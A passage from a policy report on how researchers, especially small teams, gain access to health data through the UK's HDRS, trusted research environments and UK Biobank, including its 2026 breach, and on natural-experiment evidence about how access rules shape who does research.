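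The UK government and its health and statistics chiefs commissioned two reviews of these problems, and both blamed fragmentation. *Better, broader, safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022) notes that in England 160 hospital trusts and 6,500 GP practices are separate data controllers, each legally responsible for deciding how its records are used. The review recommends a single application form, one agreed map of all the approvals, and annual publication of data on delays. It also warns that data controllers may keep a monopoly over data to obstruct competitors. If they do, academic rivalry explains some of the apparent caution about privacy.

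Sudlow (2024), in *Uniting the UK's Health Data*, found that access through NHS England still often took many months or even years. Data holders interpret the same complicated law differently, and too few staff handle governance and prepare data. Sudlow proposed a national health data service with a single access system.

The UK government announced the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) on 7 April 2025, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to the creation of the new Health Data Research Service* (2025). A year later, in a written answer to Parliament titled *Health Data Research Service*, the minister Ahmed (2026) promised that it would be operational by December 2026 and that further capabilities would follow. BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported its launch in July.

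The service exists, but researchers cannot yet use the promised access point. When the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry asked about it in June 2026, the service's chair, Nicola Blackwood, replied, "We have not built it yet." The chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, told the inquiry she hoped to reduce waits from months or years to weeks for the core NHS records, which she thought would answer the vast majority of health research questions. More complex data would take longer.

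In December, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven pilot projects, alongside 43 projects to improve the underlying technology. It described the service as still being built and reported no waiting times. Large institutions, including Great Ormond Street Hospital and UCL, lead the pilots it highlighted, though this is weak evidence of who will eventually use the service.

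A single application would help small teams a lot, because they would no longer need a specialist to deal with a dozen regulators. But HDRS must eventually cover its own costs, so it will charge. It may also exclude some AI safety research, because the UK government's *Prime Minister turbocharges medical research* limits access to work with a likely direct benefit to NHS patients. A test of whether an AI system gives patients dangerous advice would probably qualify, but a study that used medical records to investigate deception in language models might not.

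HDRS plans to leave records with their existing holders, even though one central database would be simpler to use, because people distrusted an earlier scheme to centralise them. NHS England launched that scheme, care.data, in 2013 to combine GP and hospital records for research and planning. It included patients unless they opted out, and many never noticed the leaflet that explained this. Distrust grew in early 2014 after news that an NHS body had previously sold hospital records to a society of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers. NHS England paused the scheme that year, and the government closed it in 2016. A 2021 plan to collect GP records also collapsed.

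Those failures still limit access to data. In 2024, Sudlow found that researchers could use NHS England's national GP data only for work related to COVID. Looser rules in 2013 might have sped up a few projects, but the loss of trust closed off the data to almost everyone, including large universities.

The privacy risk is real, too. Goldacre and Morley criticise sending copies of the same patient records to many sites with only names and addresses removed. Someone who knows when a neighbour had a baby and broke a leg might still recognise that neighbour's record. The privacy campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the rules make the research trustworthy.

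Most patients seem willing to share under such rules. Ivarsson told the Science and Technology Committee that only about 3–5% of people opt out of having their records used for research. According to Sudlow, surveys over 15–20 years consistently show strong support, but people want to know how others will use their data and keep it secure, and many are more cautious when an organisation might profit.

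This is a good argument for checking who uses the data, for what, and how securely. But Taylor and colleagues also had to answer the same questions for each regulator, and to write one form in the first person and another in the third. The argument doesn't justify either requirement. Cutting that duplication would help small teams most and wouldn't harm patients.

### Other countries' systems

Finland already has much of what HDRS is meant to provide. Since 2020, a state authority called Findata has issued permits for research that combines records from several holders. By law, it must decide on a complete application within three months, or six if the application is difficult, and the data is delivered after that. Ethics committees in Finland and Denmark weren't directly involved in such projects, according to *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data*. Norway required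 a separate ethics application, while France included ethics review in the application for data.

A single permit doesn't remove eligibility rules. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* notes that Statistics Netherlands, for example, requires a researcher's institution to be accredited and charges for use of its secure system.

The European Health Data Space will extend the permit model across the EU. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on research access apply only from March 2029, and those for some types of data, including genomic data, apply from 2031. Each member state will need a body that decides on permits, normally within three months of a complete application.

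Good access to health data can make trials much cheaper. Macnair and colleagues cite a heart trial that used a Swedish national registry to recruit and follow 7,244 patients for about $50 each, whereas a conventional trial may cost more than $1,000 per participant. At $50, far more institutions could afford to run a trial.

The US has moved towards stricter control of where researchers keep data. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, has long allowed approved researchers to hold copies of detailed claims records on their own secure systems. In February 2024 the agency that runs it announced that researchers would have to use a government platform instead and pay for each user. Researchers objected that the fees would shut out students and less wealthy institutions, and that the platform would limit what they could do with the data. The agency postponed the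 change and asked for comments.

The effect on small teams would have been mixed. A team with a single analyst would have had to pay the platform's fee but would no longer have needed its own secure server. A large department, which can buy one copy of the data and share it and one server among many projects, would have lost that saving.

Since 25 January 2025, the NIH has required researchers who get new or renewed access to controlled human genomic data from its repositories to confirm that their systems meet a security standard, NIST SP 800-171. The widely used second revision has 110 requirements, including two-factor login, encryption, records of who opened which files, staff training and a plan for responding to breaches. The NIH accepts the institution's own statement that it complies, without requiring outside certification.

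A small laboratory that used to analyse genomes on an ordinary office server now has three main options. It can bring that server up to the standard, which means documenting and maintaining every control. It can instead use its university's secure system, if there is one, or rent space from a cloud provider that meets the standard. Renting is probably cheapest for a laboratory with one or two projects, but someone still has to set up the accounts correctly, train the users and keep the data from leaving the system.

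## Do trusted research environments widen or narrow access?

A trusted research environment (TRE) can save a small laboratory from building its own secure system, because the data holder or another operator runs one for it. In return, researchers pay charges, wait for someone to check their results and accept limits on the software they can use. This trade is probably worthwhile for small teams doing ordinary statistics. It is much less worthwhile for AI research, because TREs typically block the online services that run closed models, and their staff have no easy way to tell whether a trained model contains patient data.

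### How a TRE works

A researcher first has to become accredited. The operator checks who they are and where they work, and usually requires a course on confidentiality. The data holder, often advised by a committee, then decides whether to approve the project based on the research question, the data the team wants and the likely public benefit.

After approval, the researcher analyses the data on the operator's computers through a remote connection. Some facilities, such as the US census data centres, have traditionally made researchers travel to a secure room instead.

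The last step is output checking, a review of results before they leave the facility to make sure they reveal nothing about individuals. This is hard because a table can reveal information about someone even after the researcher hides the small numbers. For example, if a table covers 50 patients in one village and shows 30 with mild disease, 17 with moderate disease and a blank for severe disease, the blank must stand for three people. UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds genetic and health data on 500,000 volunteers, therefore tells researchers to leave hidden numbers out of their totals. If a checker rejects a table, the researcher has to revise and resubmit it.

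Many UK facilities organise these controls around the Five Safes, a framework that the Office for National Statistics first published in 2003 with four parts. UK Biobank also adopted it, although it had no TRE when it opened to researchers in 2012 and let them download the data.

| Part of the framework | What UK Biobank did in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Safe data | Removed names and other identifying details |
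| Safe projects | Approved only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Vetted the researchers |
| Safe settings | Made institutions sign a contract to keep the data secure |
| Safe outputs | Reviewed researchers' publications |

So a contract counted as a safe setting, and looking at the published paper counted as a check on outputs. The Five Safes framework is a useful list of what can go wrong, but each operator decides how strict to be about each item. Two facilities that follow it can therefore put very different burdens on an applicant.

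### Three designs

OpenSAFELY, the UK Biobank Research Analysis Platform and the US All of Us Researcher Workbench all keep health data on a central system, but they differ in who can use them and how much it costs.

| | OpenSAFELY | UK Biobank platform | All of Us Workbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | GP records in England | Genetic and health data on UK volunteers | Genetic and health data on US volunteers |
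| What researchers see | Dummy data, then results | De-identified individual records | De-identified individual records |
| Who qualifies | Teams whose leader's organisation has a contract with NHS England | Researchers at organisations with a record of health research | Researchers whose institution has signed an agreement |
| Approval of each project | Yes | Yes | Not in advance |
| Price | £25,000 per project | Access fee plus computing | Computing, after a starting credit |

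The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed OpenSAFELY during the pandemic, and NHS England controls the data. Researchers write their code on their own computers and test it on randomly generated dummy data. The secure system then runs the code on the real records. NHS England says this lets analysts work without ever accessing patient-level data. Accredited users can view the results inside the system and ask for their release.

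This design greatly reduces the privacy risk, but few organisations had used it by the end of 2024. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), analysts from 32 organisations were running 181 projects. The platform was free at the time, so price can't explain the small number of organisations. A more likely reason is that NHS England didn't open it to research beyond COVID until February 2026.

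Established users may also have an advantage. The Bennett Institute (2025) describes teams at Bristol, Manchester and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine as very close collaborators who help develop the tools and check outputs. But all users share their code, so a newcomer can reuse work that a larger team has already done.

When NHS England widened the permitted research, it also introduced the £25,000 charge, which is more than two and a half times the £9,641 it charges for a single delivery of two datasets. The new charge would take half the budget of a £50,000 project but only 2.5% of a £1 million grant. Teams without funding could still apply, according to the OpenSAFELY project form, but they have to raise a purchase order before running code on real records.

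OpenSAFELY's timetable and eligibility rules could easily exclude a team that had the money. NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* gave the pilot, which runs until 31 March 2027, a single application window from 23 February to 30 April 2026, so a fellow who started in May would have missed it. The user application form from OpenSAFELY (2026) requires the project leader's organisation to hold a data-sharing contract with NHS England and anyone who runs code to have a UK phone number.

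UK Biobank has far more users than OpenSAFELY. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries. It also reports that intelligence officials raised concerns in 2025 about the share of successful applications from China, which was one in five. Consent explains part of the difference between the two platforms. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to let academic and commercial researchers around the world use their data, while the patients in OpenSAFELY never individually signed up for research.

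UK Biobank also removes some of the usual paperwork. Its own ethics approval covers the projects that use its data, so researchers don't need separate approval, and everyone signs the same non-negotiable contract. But an institution must show a track record of health research, which a new AI safety nonprofit would probably lack. Individuals must belong to a recognised research organisation, which rules out independent researchers.

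UK Biobank's standard fee for three years was £9,000 before tax in 2024, according to Research Professional News' *Donor-funded scheme aims to redress geographic imbalance*. Students and researchers in lower-income countries pay £500. Each extra institution on a project costs another £1,000, according to UK Biobank's price list, so four small groups working together would pay £3,000 more than one university with the same number of people.

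Users also pay for computing. Everyone gets £40 of credit on joining, and UK Biobank offered new projects a further £1,000 until summer 2026. UK Biobank also distributes $500,000 a year in credits donated by Amazon to people who are early in their careers or in poorer countries. But its *Draft financial support for researchers* defines an early-career researcher as someone within an academic institution, which would exclude the staff of a nonprofit evaluator.

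Low fees have not been enough to bring in many researchers from poorer countries. They had run only about 50 projects in 12 years, Research Professional News reported in 2024. More than 4,000 projects downloaded UK Biobank's data over roughly the same period, so their share was around 1%. (The count of 50 must exclude China.)

Nearly all of that time came before UK Biobank moved most work onto its platform, so the figure shows how unequal the download model was, but not whether the platform is better. There is good reason to expect some improvement, because few institutions anywhere could store the full genome data, which runs to petabytes (millions of gigabytes). In Bio-IT World's *UK Biobank Pivoting to Platform-Only Model For Big Data Sharing* (2024), Mark Effingham, a UK Biobank executive, said researchers in poorer countries could now work with the data in exactly the same way as well-resourced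 ones. They do have the same access to the files, but they don't have the same budget to analyse them.

All of Us, an NIH programme, puts most of the work on the institution. A university signs one agreement that covers its researchers. Each researcher verifies their identity, takes a training course and signs a code of conduct, and can then start any number of projects without committee approval for each one. The programme publishes a description of every project so that others can object. It charges no access fee and gives new users a few hundred dollars of computing credit.

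In the earlier formula, the agreement is a fixed cost, and each further project adds almost no paperwork. A small college can manage that, and historically Black colleges have signed agreements, as have the largest research universities. However, a signed agreement doesn't show that anyone at the college uses the data, and a researcher with no institution can't register.

### The 2026 breach at UK Biobank

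In April 2026, an anonymous tip led UK Biobank to three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, offering its participants' data for sale. One described records for all 500,000 participants. The data had no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought it. More than 160 listings on Xianyu mentioned UK Biobank, and some of these also mentioned All of Us. Most offered consultancy or statistics that were already public.

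Staff at the Chinese hospitals involved gave UK Biobank an account of two of the cases, but UK Biobank couldn't independently verify it. They said a postgraduate at one hospital, who was not registered on the project, and a temporary employee at another had each used a colleague's login and exported the records from the platform. This was possible because researchers were allowed to export their results and nobody checked the files, although UK Biobank's rules prohibited downloading individual records.

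The breach followed a series of accidents in which researchers uploaded patient data along with the code that journals often ask them to publish. One of these datasets contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. BMJ Group reports that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices.

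At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April and stopped all running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), a message to users, chief executive Collins then announced a phased return from September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that on 22 October he was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records. By December the University of Manchester was inviting researchers to a briefing on the staged reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

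Researchers complained to UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines and funded milestones. UK Biobank has extended every project by six months, but the extension doesn't lengthen anyone's salary or fellowship. About 1,200 older projects could presumably keep working during the closure because they still held copies of the data from before the platform became compulsory, but newer projects had no data to work on. UK Biobank also stopped accepting applications for new projects, and hoped to resume late in 2026.

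Few participants seem to have lost trust. By 22 May, 276 people, or about one in 1,800, had asked to withdraw because of the breach. The public reaction was small compared with the collapse of care.data, and the government, rather than the public, insisted on the closure.

The new rules will make access harder for a while. Collins says that users won't be able to download any results at first, and that staff will later check a limited number by hand. UK Biobank estimates that checking every result by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. The target dates for this system range from the end of 2026 to mid-2027.

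Access also depends on the conduct of the whole institution. Collins will readmit only researchers whose institutions have completed their training, submitted annual reports and deleted old data. In June, about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless. Such rules can be harder on a large university than on a group with one finished project, because the university has to trace data from dozens of them, although it has a research office to do this.

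Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that this kind of supervision should continue for as long as researchers use the data, because approval at the start can't prevent later misuse. The breach supports that view, since UK Biobank had approved all the projects involved. But continuous supervision turns a one-time overhead into a yearly one, which is hardest on a team with a single project.

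Stricter checks can also open up more data. In 2025 UK Biobank agreed with NHS England and the government not to put GP records on the platform until it could check outputs. Once the checking system works, the platform's users should get records that were previously off limits to them.

### What pooling saves

Sharing a secure system costs far less per researcher than comparable security would cost a three-person team. Wellcome, a research foundation, gave UK Biobank £20 million to set up its platform, or about £700 for each of its 28,582 researchers. Assuming an output checker costs £50,000 a year, 80 of them would cost £4 million a year, or £140 per researcher.

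These savings reach small teams only if someone else keeps paying the shared costs. At UK Biobank, Amazon donates computing credits, and drug companies pay the application costs of researchers in poorer countries. When OpenSAFELY's operator decided to recover its costs from users, the price went from nothing to £25,000 in little more than a year.

A failure in a shared system also affects all its users at once. When three groups misused UK Biobank's data, tens of thousands of other people lost access for about half a year. A large department could move its staff to other datasets, but a small team whose only project depended on the platform had to stop.

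On balance, TREs probably widen access for researchers who belong to a recognised institution but lack money for secure computers. They do little for people without an institution, because accreditation still depends on having one. This would be easy to test if operators published applications, approvals and waiting times by institution size, but the figures above cover only the numbers of researchers, projects and countries.

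### Why AI research is a poor fit

TREs normally block the open internet so that researchers can't send records elsewhere. Unless the operator arranges a private connection to a closed model, the team has to bring in an open-weight one, as Normand and colleagues did in Cheshire and Merseyside. Such a study may therefore test a different model from the one doctors use.

Bringing a model into a TRE can be a problem too. Researchers may have to ask the operator to import and approve each software package instead of downloading it themselves. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists new controls on uploads from untrusted sources among the conditions for reopening. These controls are sensible because malicious software could leak data, but they could also delay a team that wants to test a model released last week.

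Graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, are often scarce in TREs. Many TREs were designed for statistics, which ordinary processors handle well. In a small facility, a single AI project can occupy all the graphics processors. Cloud-based platforms can rent more, but the user pays. At an assumed £3 an hour for one high-end chip, UK Biobank's £40 joining credit would cover about 13 hours, and the £1,000 project credit about two weeks.

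Medical imaging researchers met a similar problem in 2024, when UK Biobank made its platform the default way to use its data. They objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank let some institutions continue to download data. About 200 institutions had valid exemptions in June 2026, most of them due to expire by the end of the year. An exemption helps only teams that can store and process the images themselves, so the exemptions favoured institutions that already had enough computing capacity.

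OpenSAFELY avoids many privacy problems by never showing anyone a patient's record, but this also rules out some safety research. In the Cheshire and Merseyside study, a clinician judged whether the model had understood each patient, which nobody could do in OpenSAFELY. OpenSAFELY would be better suited to studying whole populations, such as whether prescribing errors fell after GP practices adopted an AI tool, provided the records showed which practices had done so.

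The hardest problem comes when researchers want to take out a model they have trained on patient data. The model can memorise some of its training examples, especially unusual ones. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce that data. Output checkers, who can read through a table of 20 numbers, can't search billions of parameters for a patient's data.

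A model can also reveal personal information without reproducing a record. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data than about new ones. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has some details about a person uses this difference to guess whether that person was in the training set. If the training set came from an HIV clinic, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis. Some simpler methods are riskier still. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, contains past patients' data because it classifies each new patient by comparison with similar past ones.

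Two UK projects have tried to help TRE staff handle this. GRAIMATTER, led from the University of Dundee in 2022, brought together specialists in computing, law and ethics to write guidance on releasing trained models. It recommended that teams plan for release from the start of a project and run simulated attacks on a model before it leaves the TRE. SACRO followed in 2023 with software that checks tables and other statistics as researchers produce them. The software flags likely problems, and a person makes the final decision.

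SACRO could shorten the queue for ordinary results, which would help small teams most. Simulated attacks on models can reveal problems, but they are less conclusive because a better attack might work where the simulated ones failed. The attacks also take computing time and expertise that a small facility may not have, so a cautious operator could reasonably refuse to release any large model.

For many AI safety studies, the checks on what researchers take out of a trusted research environment won't be a problem. A team that tests an existing model needs to take out only the model's scores, which are as easy to check as any other statistic. Checking is harder when researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on patient records, or want to share the internal numbers it computes while reading them, because people can sometimes reconstruct text from such numbers.

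One alternative is to keep the trained model inside the TRE and let other researchers use it there. NHS England took this approach with Foresight, a model trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people, but paused the project in 2025 after complaints from doctors' organisations. The privacy group medConfidential argues that the project's preprint contains no evidence of the success its supporters have claimed. To test the supporters' claims, outside researchers would need accreditation, an approved project and time on the facility's computers, because they can't download the model.

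## Does restricting access change who does research and what they study?

In other sciences, cheaper or simpler access has usually brought in new researchers and new topics. The evidence that tighter rules drive small institutions out is much weaker. When the US sharply tightened its security rules for dangerous pathogens, each paper became far more expensive to produce, but a few big institutions did not take over the field.

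Most of this evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a change affects some researchers and not others for reasons largely unrelated to their work. The unaffected group then shows roughly what would have happened without the change.

| Case | What changed | Newcomers | Less prestigious institutions | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census records, 1994–2019 | Distance to a secure room, but not the rules | More local economists used the records | Distance held them back more | Shift towards questions the records can answer |
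| Landsat satellite images, 1995 | Lower price, and sharing became legal | Gained | Gained | More new places and subjects |
| Research mice, 1998–99 | Simpler, free licence | Gained | No data | More new subjects |
| Dangerous pathogens, 2001–02 | Stricter security rules, along with more funding | Kept arriving, but authors also left faster | No sign of a few dominant institutions | No data |

### Census data centres

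The US Census Bureau gives researchers access to confidential records on individual people and businesses through secure data centres, which work much like other trusted research environments. An economist also has to show how the research would benefit the Bureau, pass a background check and swear an oath of confidentiality. The centres allowed no remote access until a pilot began in 2019.

In *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) searched more than 90,000 articles published by US-based economists between 1991 and 2019 for use of confidential microdata. They found 589 papers that used it, by 525 authors at 122 institutions. Of these papers, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five economics journals, compared with 38% of other papers. They were also more likely to have an author from a top-ten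 department, but the difference was smaller (42% compared with 35%).

These figures can't show whether the rules kept other people out. Papers based on the records are 50% more likely to appear in a top-five journal than the same authors' other papers, and experienced researchers may know this and choose the records more often. The count of institutions, 122 of the 342 in the whole sample, also overstates how concentrated the field is, because any set of 589 papers would miss many small departments.

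*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) comes closer to showing cause and effect. The Bureau opened 31 data centres around the country between 1994 and 2019. Universities had to compete for them, but the National Science Foundation, which helped fund them, wanted to spread them geographically, and some opened years late. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had a centre nearby. The timing therefore probably had little to do with which departments were improving.

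The study followed 10,060 economists who do empirical work. It compared those whose university had a centre with those whose university didn't, allowing for each person's usual output and for trends at universities of similar rank. After a centre opened:

- Papers that used the records rose by 116–118% of the average.
- Papers in top journals rose by about 18%.
- Papers that policy documents cited rose by about 14%.

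The first figure is relative to a low base, because the average economist published only 0.005 such papers a year, or one every 200 years. In a department with 50 empirical economists, a new centre would lead to about one extra paper using the records every three and a half years, and slightly more than one extra top-journal paper every year. Most of the benefit must therefore have reached people who weren't using the records.

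When Nagaraj and Tranchero exclude everyone who had used the records, the gains shrink by only 21–25%, so most of the gains came from economists who hadn't used them. They think these economists learned from colleagues, since the gains appeared only among people who cited research based on the records or had many colleagues who used them. Other support for empirical work might have arrived at the same time as a new centre and explained some of the gains. But theoretical economists at the same universities didn't benefit, and the departments neither grew nor hired more star economists.

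Use of the records fell by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre, and one administrator said that an hour's commute was enough to stop someone from ever applying. Researchers with money could hire an assistant, get the assistant through the background check and send them to the centre instead. Among people more than five miles from a centre, those with outside funding accounted for most of the use.

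Distance was also a bigger obstacle for economists at lower-ranked universities and at universities outside the consortium that ran the local centre. People outside a consortium usually paid $15,000–20,000 a year in access fees, which members didn't have to pay.

This is good evidence that an inconvenience weighs more on researchers with less money, but it doesn't show how the confidentiality rules affect research. When a new centre opened, the journey became shorter and more people nearby heard about the data, but the centre required the same application, background check and review of results as every other. Nagaraj and colleagues also caution that the result "does not speak to" whether the current regulations help or hinder research. Quoting the 116% as the effect of the confidentiality rules therefore misreads the study. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar researchers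 under stricter and looser rules.

The centres also influenced what economists studied. In a given year, an economist with a local centre was 9.3% more likely to publish on a topic common in census-based research, even after Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded papers that used the records directly. For other topics, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

Nagaraj and colleagues warn that rich restricted data may itself narrow a field by drawing researchers toward the questions it can answer and away from collecting their own data, which might have led to unique insights. They haven't yet measured how often this happens. The economist Robert Solow was similarly concerned about people choosing marginal questions because an "enormous bunch of data" was available.

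Strict rules can also push researchers to study other countries. Some of Nagaraj and Tranchero's interviewees said that other countries' government records were often just as useful and easier to get. An economist who gives up on the US records can stay productive by studying, say, Denmark, so fewer economists study the US even though the total number of economists doesn't fall.

### Cheaper satellite images

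Landsat is a US programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. In 1985 the government transferred it to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and barred buyers from sharing them. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images with one another for free.

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) estimates that a typical study of environmental change needed at least six images. These would have cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards, or nothing if a colleague already had them.

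To separate this change from the general growth of science, the researchers divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others. Cheaper access should have mattered most where there were plenty of images to buy. After 1995, research on the well-covered blocks tripled relative to the rest, although from a low base, since the average block had only 0.15 papers a year. The result held when the team excluded China, where science was growing quickly. Other research in the Earth and environmental sciences showed no similar jump.

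Researchers with smaller budgets gained most. Publications grew faster at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. But even a university ranked 150th probably has lawyers, librarians and permanent staff, so the comparison is weak evidence about a nonprofit with three employees.

The newcomers also studied different things. Nagaraj and colleagues compared papers from 1995 onwards that had at least one earlier Landsat user among their authors with papers that had none:

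| | Newcomers | Earlier users |
|---|---|---|
| Places studied for the first time | 3,982 | 1,965 |
| New words per abstract | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Journals new to Landsat research | 1,275 | 486 |

Newcomers wrote more papers, which explains part of the difference in places and journals. Even after allowing for that, they were 15% more likely to study somewhere new. They also tended to study places closer to home. Outside the US, the average newly studied place was 3,196 km from the people who studied it, whereas the earlier users would have been 5,799 km away. One group of new words concerned a freshwater snail that spreads the disease schistosomiasis. A researcher in China has an obvious reason to study that snail, but Western scientists might never have thought of it.

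The evidence on places and topics is weaker than the evidence on the number of papers. Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates for study locations descriptive rather than causal, because they don't rely on the comparison between well-covered and poorly covered blocks. As for topics, newcomers to any growing field probably bring some new vocabulary, whatever happens to prices.

The price cut and the end of the sharing ban came together, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. This makes the study less useful for judging compliance overhead, because only the ban was a rule that researchers had to follow. The data also stop in 2005, before the Landsat archive opened in 2008, which NASA's *Open Data* describes as a foundational shift. The study therefore measures what happened when images became cheaper but were still expensive.

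### Simpler licences for research mice

The restrictions on research mice were more like the terms that AI companies set, because the main obstacle was a contract. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on the methods for engineering oncomice, which are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can turn off a gene in one type of tissue.

DuPont's licence required scientists to report progress every year and limited how they could share mice with colleagues. It also entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial product that came out of the research. Very few institutions signed it. Some scientists swapped mice informally, against their universities' advice. A laboratory could try to engineer its own mice, but this took at least 18 months and might still have infringed the patents.

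The NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont that eased the company's restrictions on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and on oncomice in 1999. Academic researchers got a free licence with a simple contract, and DuPont gave up its claims on their later discoveries. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* stresses that DuPont could still earn money from commercial applications.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) counted how often later research cited 2,171 articles that had each introduced a new mouse. The agreements covered the mice in 130 of these articles. Most of the others described "knock-out" mice, which had always been easy to get because the University of Utah never enforced its patent.

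Citations to the 130 articles rose by 30% relative to the rest. Most of that increase came from people, institutions and subjects with no earlier connection to the mouse in question:

| Change in citations | New to that mouse | Not new to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13%, not significant |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | Slight fall, not significant |

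The effect also grew, from 22% in the first three years to 43% later. That makes sense if researchers need time to plan projects around a mouse they couldn't use before.

The two agreements had different effects. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and once they became available, citations in basic research journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied journals. Oncomice were already available from the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit supplier, but anyone who used them without a licence risked a lawsuit. For these mice, the agreement mainly removed DuPont's claims on later work, and citations rose by 57% in applied journals but not in basic ones. Difficulty getting the mice seems to have discouraged basic research, and the conditions on their use applied research. The Cre-lox estimate comes from only 28 articles, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

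*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the final version of the study, found that scientists did not create fewer new mice after licences became looser. An obvious objection to looser licences had been that scientists would have less reason to create mice they couldn't control. The paper also confirmed that new researchers entered and that research became more varied.

However, "new" here only means not having used a particular mouse before, so a rich Harvard laboratory could count as new just as a small college could. The study therefore shows that complicated licences kept people out, but not that those people worked at less prestigious institutions.

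### Stricter rules for dangerous pathogens

Access became easier in the Landsat and mouse cases, but the US made dangerous pathogens harder to access. After someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in autumn 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which restricted who could have access to a list of "select agents", and another law followed in 2002. Earlier regulations had dealt mainly with transfers between laboratories and with staff training, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*.

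Elizabeth Casman, Beatrice Dias and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after these laws. They had expected research to become centralised around a few gatekeeper institutions that could afford to comply, but CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that this didn't happen and that there was no mass exodus of US scientists. More organisations joined the research networks after 2002, and new authors kept arriving. But authors also came and went faster than before, which didn't happen in research on a common bacterium that the team used for comparison.

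The cost per paper rose sharply. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and three afterwards. The cost per Ebola paper roughly doubled. Some researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going on guards, security cameras and walls. They had to report exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory.

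Staff also had to wait much longer to start work. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army research institute, told Grant that in 1998 she got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month. By 2010, new staff were waiting six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where they would train.

The papers-per-dollar figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules because, as Graber points out in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, the government increased funding at the same time. A sudden increase in funding would reduce the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, since new laboratories cost a lot before they produce any results and new teams take years to publish. The ideal comparison would be a field that received a similar funding increase but no new rules.

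The funding also makes the encouraging result on concentration harder to interpret, because it may have paid for guards and cameras at institutions that would otherwise have dropped out. Under the same rules without the extra money, small laboratories could easily have done worse. The data also can't show whether a laboratory that stopped publishing on these pathogens had given up its samples to avoid the paperwork.

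The rules' effect on who took part seems clearest in international work. US researchers wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, specifically on projects that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. This is surprising because those projects were safer. Perhaps people avoided anything that looked as if it might cause trouble. Joint work on Ebola grew but wasn't easy. Hensley had spent nine months trying to get a German institute to send a sample of a different virus, which had killed a US soldier.

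When a rule restricts only funding, researchers who can find other money can still do the work. From 2001 to 2009, the US government would not fund research on newly created lines of human embryonic stem cells, but laboratories could study them with private or state money. We expect such a rule to favour institutions with wealthy donors, even if their compliance offices are no better than anyone else's.

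### When the results carry over to AI safety

Easier access brings in new people only if lack of access was stopping them. A geographer with Landsat images needed little more than training and a computer, and a mouse geneticist already had a laboratory. Interpretability research looks similar, since a student who can already study an open-weight model would need little extra equipment to study a closed one if a company offered the same access. The trial with 153 novices is different, because it would have needed a laboratory and a large budget even with instant approval.

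The effect of restricting access also depends on whether researchers have a good substitute. Landsat had no competitors until the early 1990s, and engineering a new mouse took at least 18 months. An AI safety researcher who can't get access to a closed model can download an open-weight one the same day. This should make restrictions less likely to drive people out of the field but more likely to change what they study, much as some economists turned to other countries' records.

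Time probably matters more in AI safety than in any of these cases. A satellite image from 1985 is still useful for measuring forest loss since then, and researchers were still finding new uses for the mice years after the agreements. An economist who waits a year for census records still gets the same records, but an AI company may replace its model while a researcher waits for access. So these studies probably understate the harm from delay, and they may overstate how long the benefits would last if a company opened up a single model.

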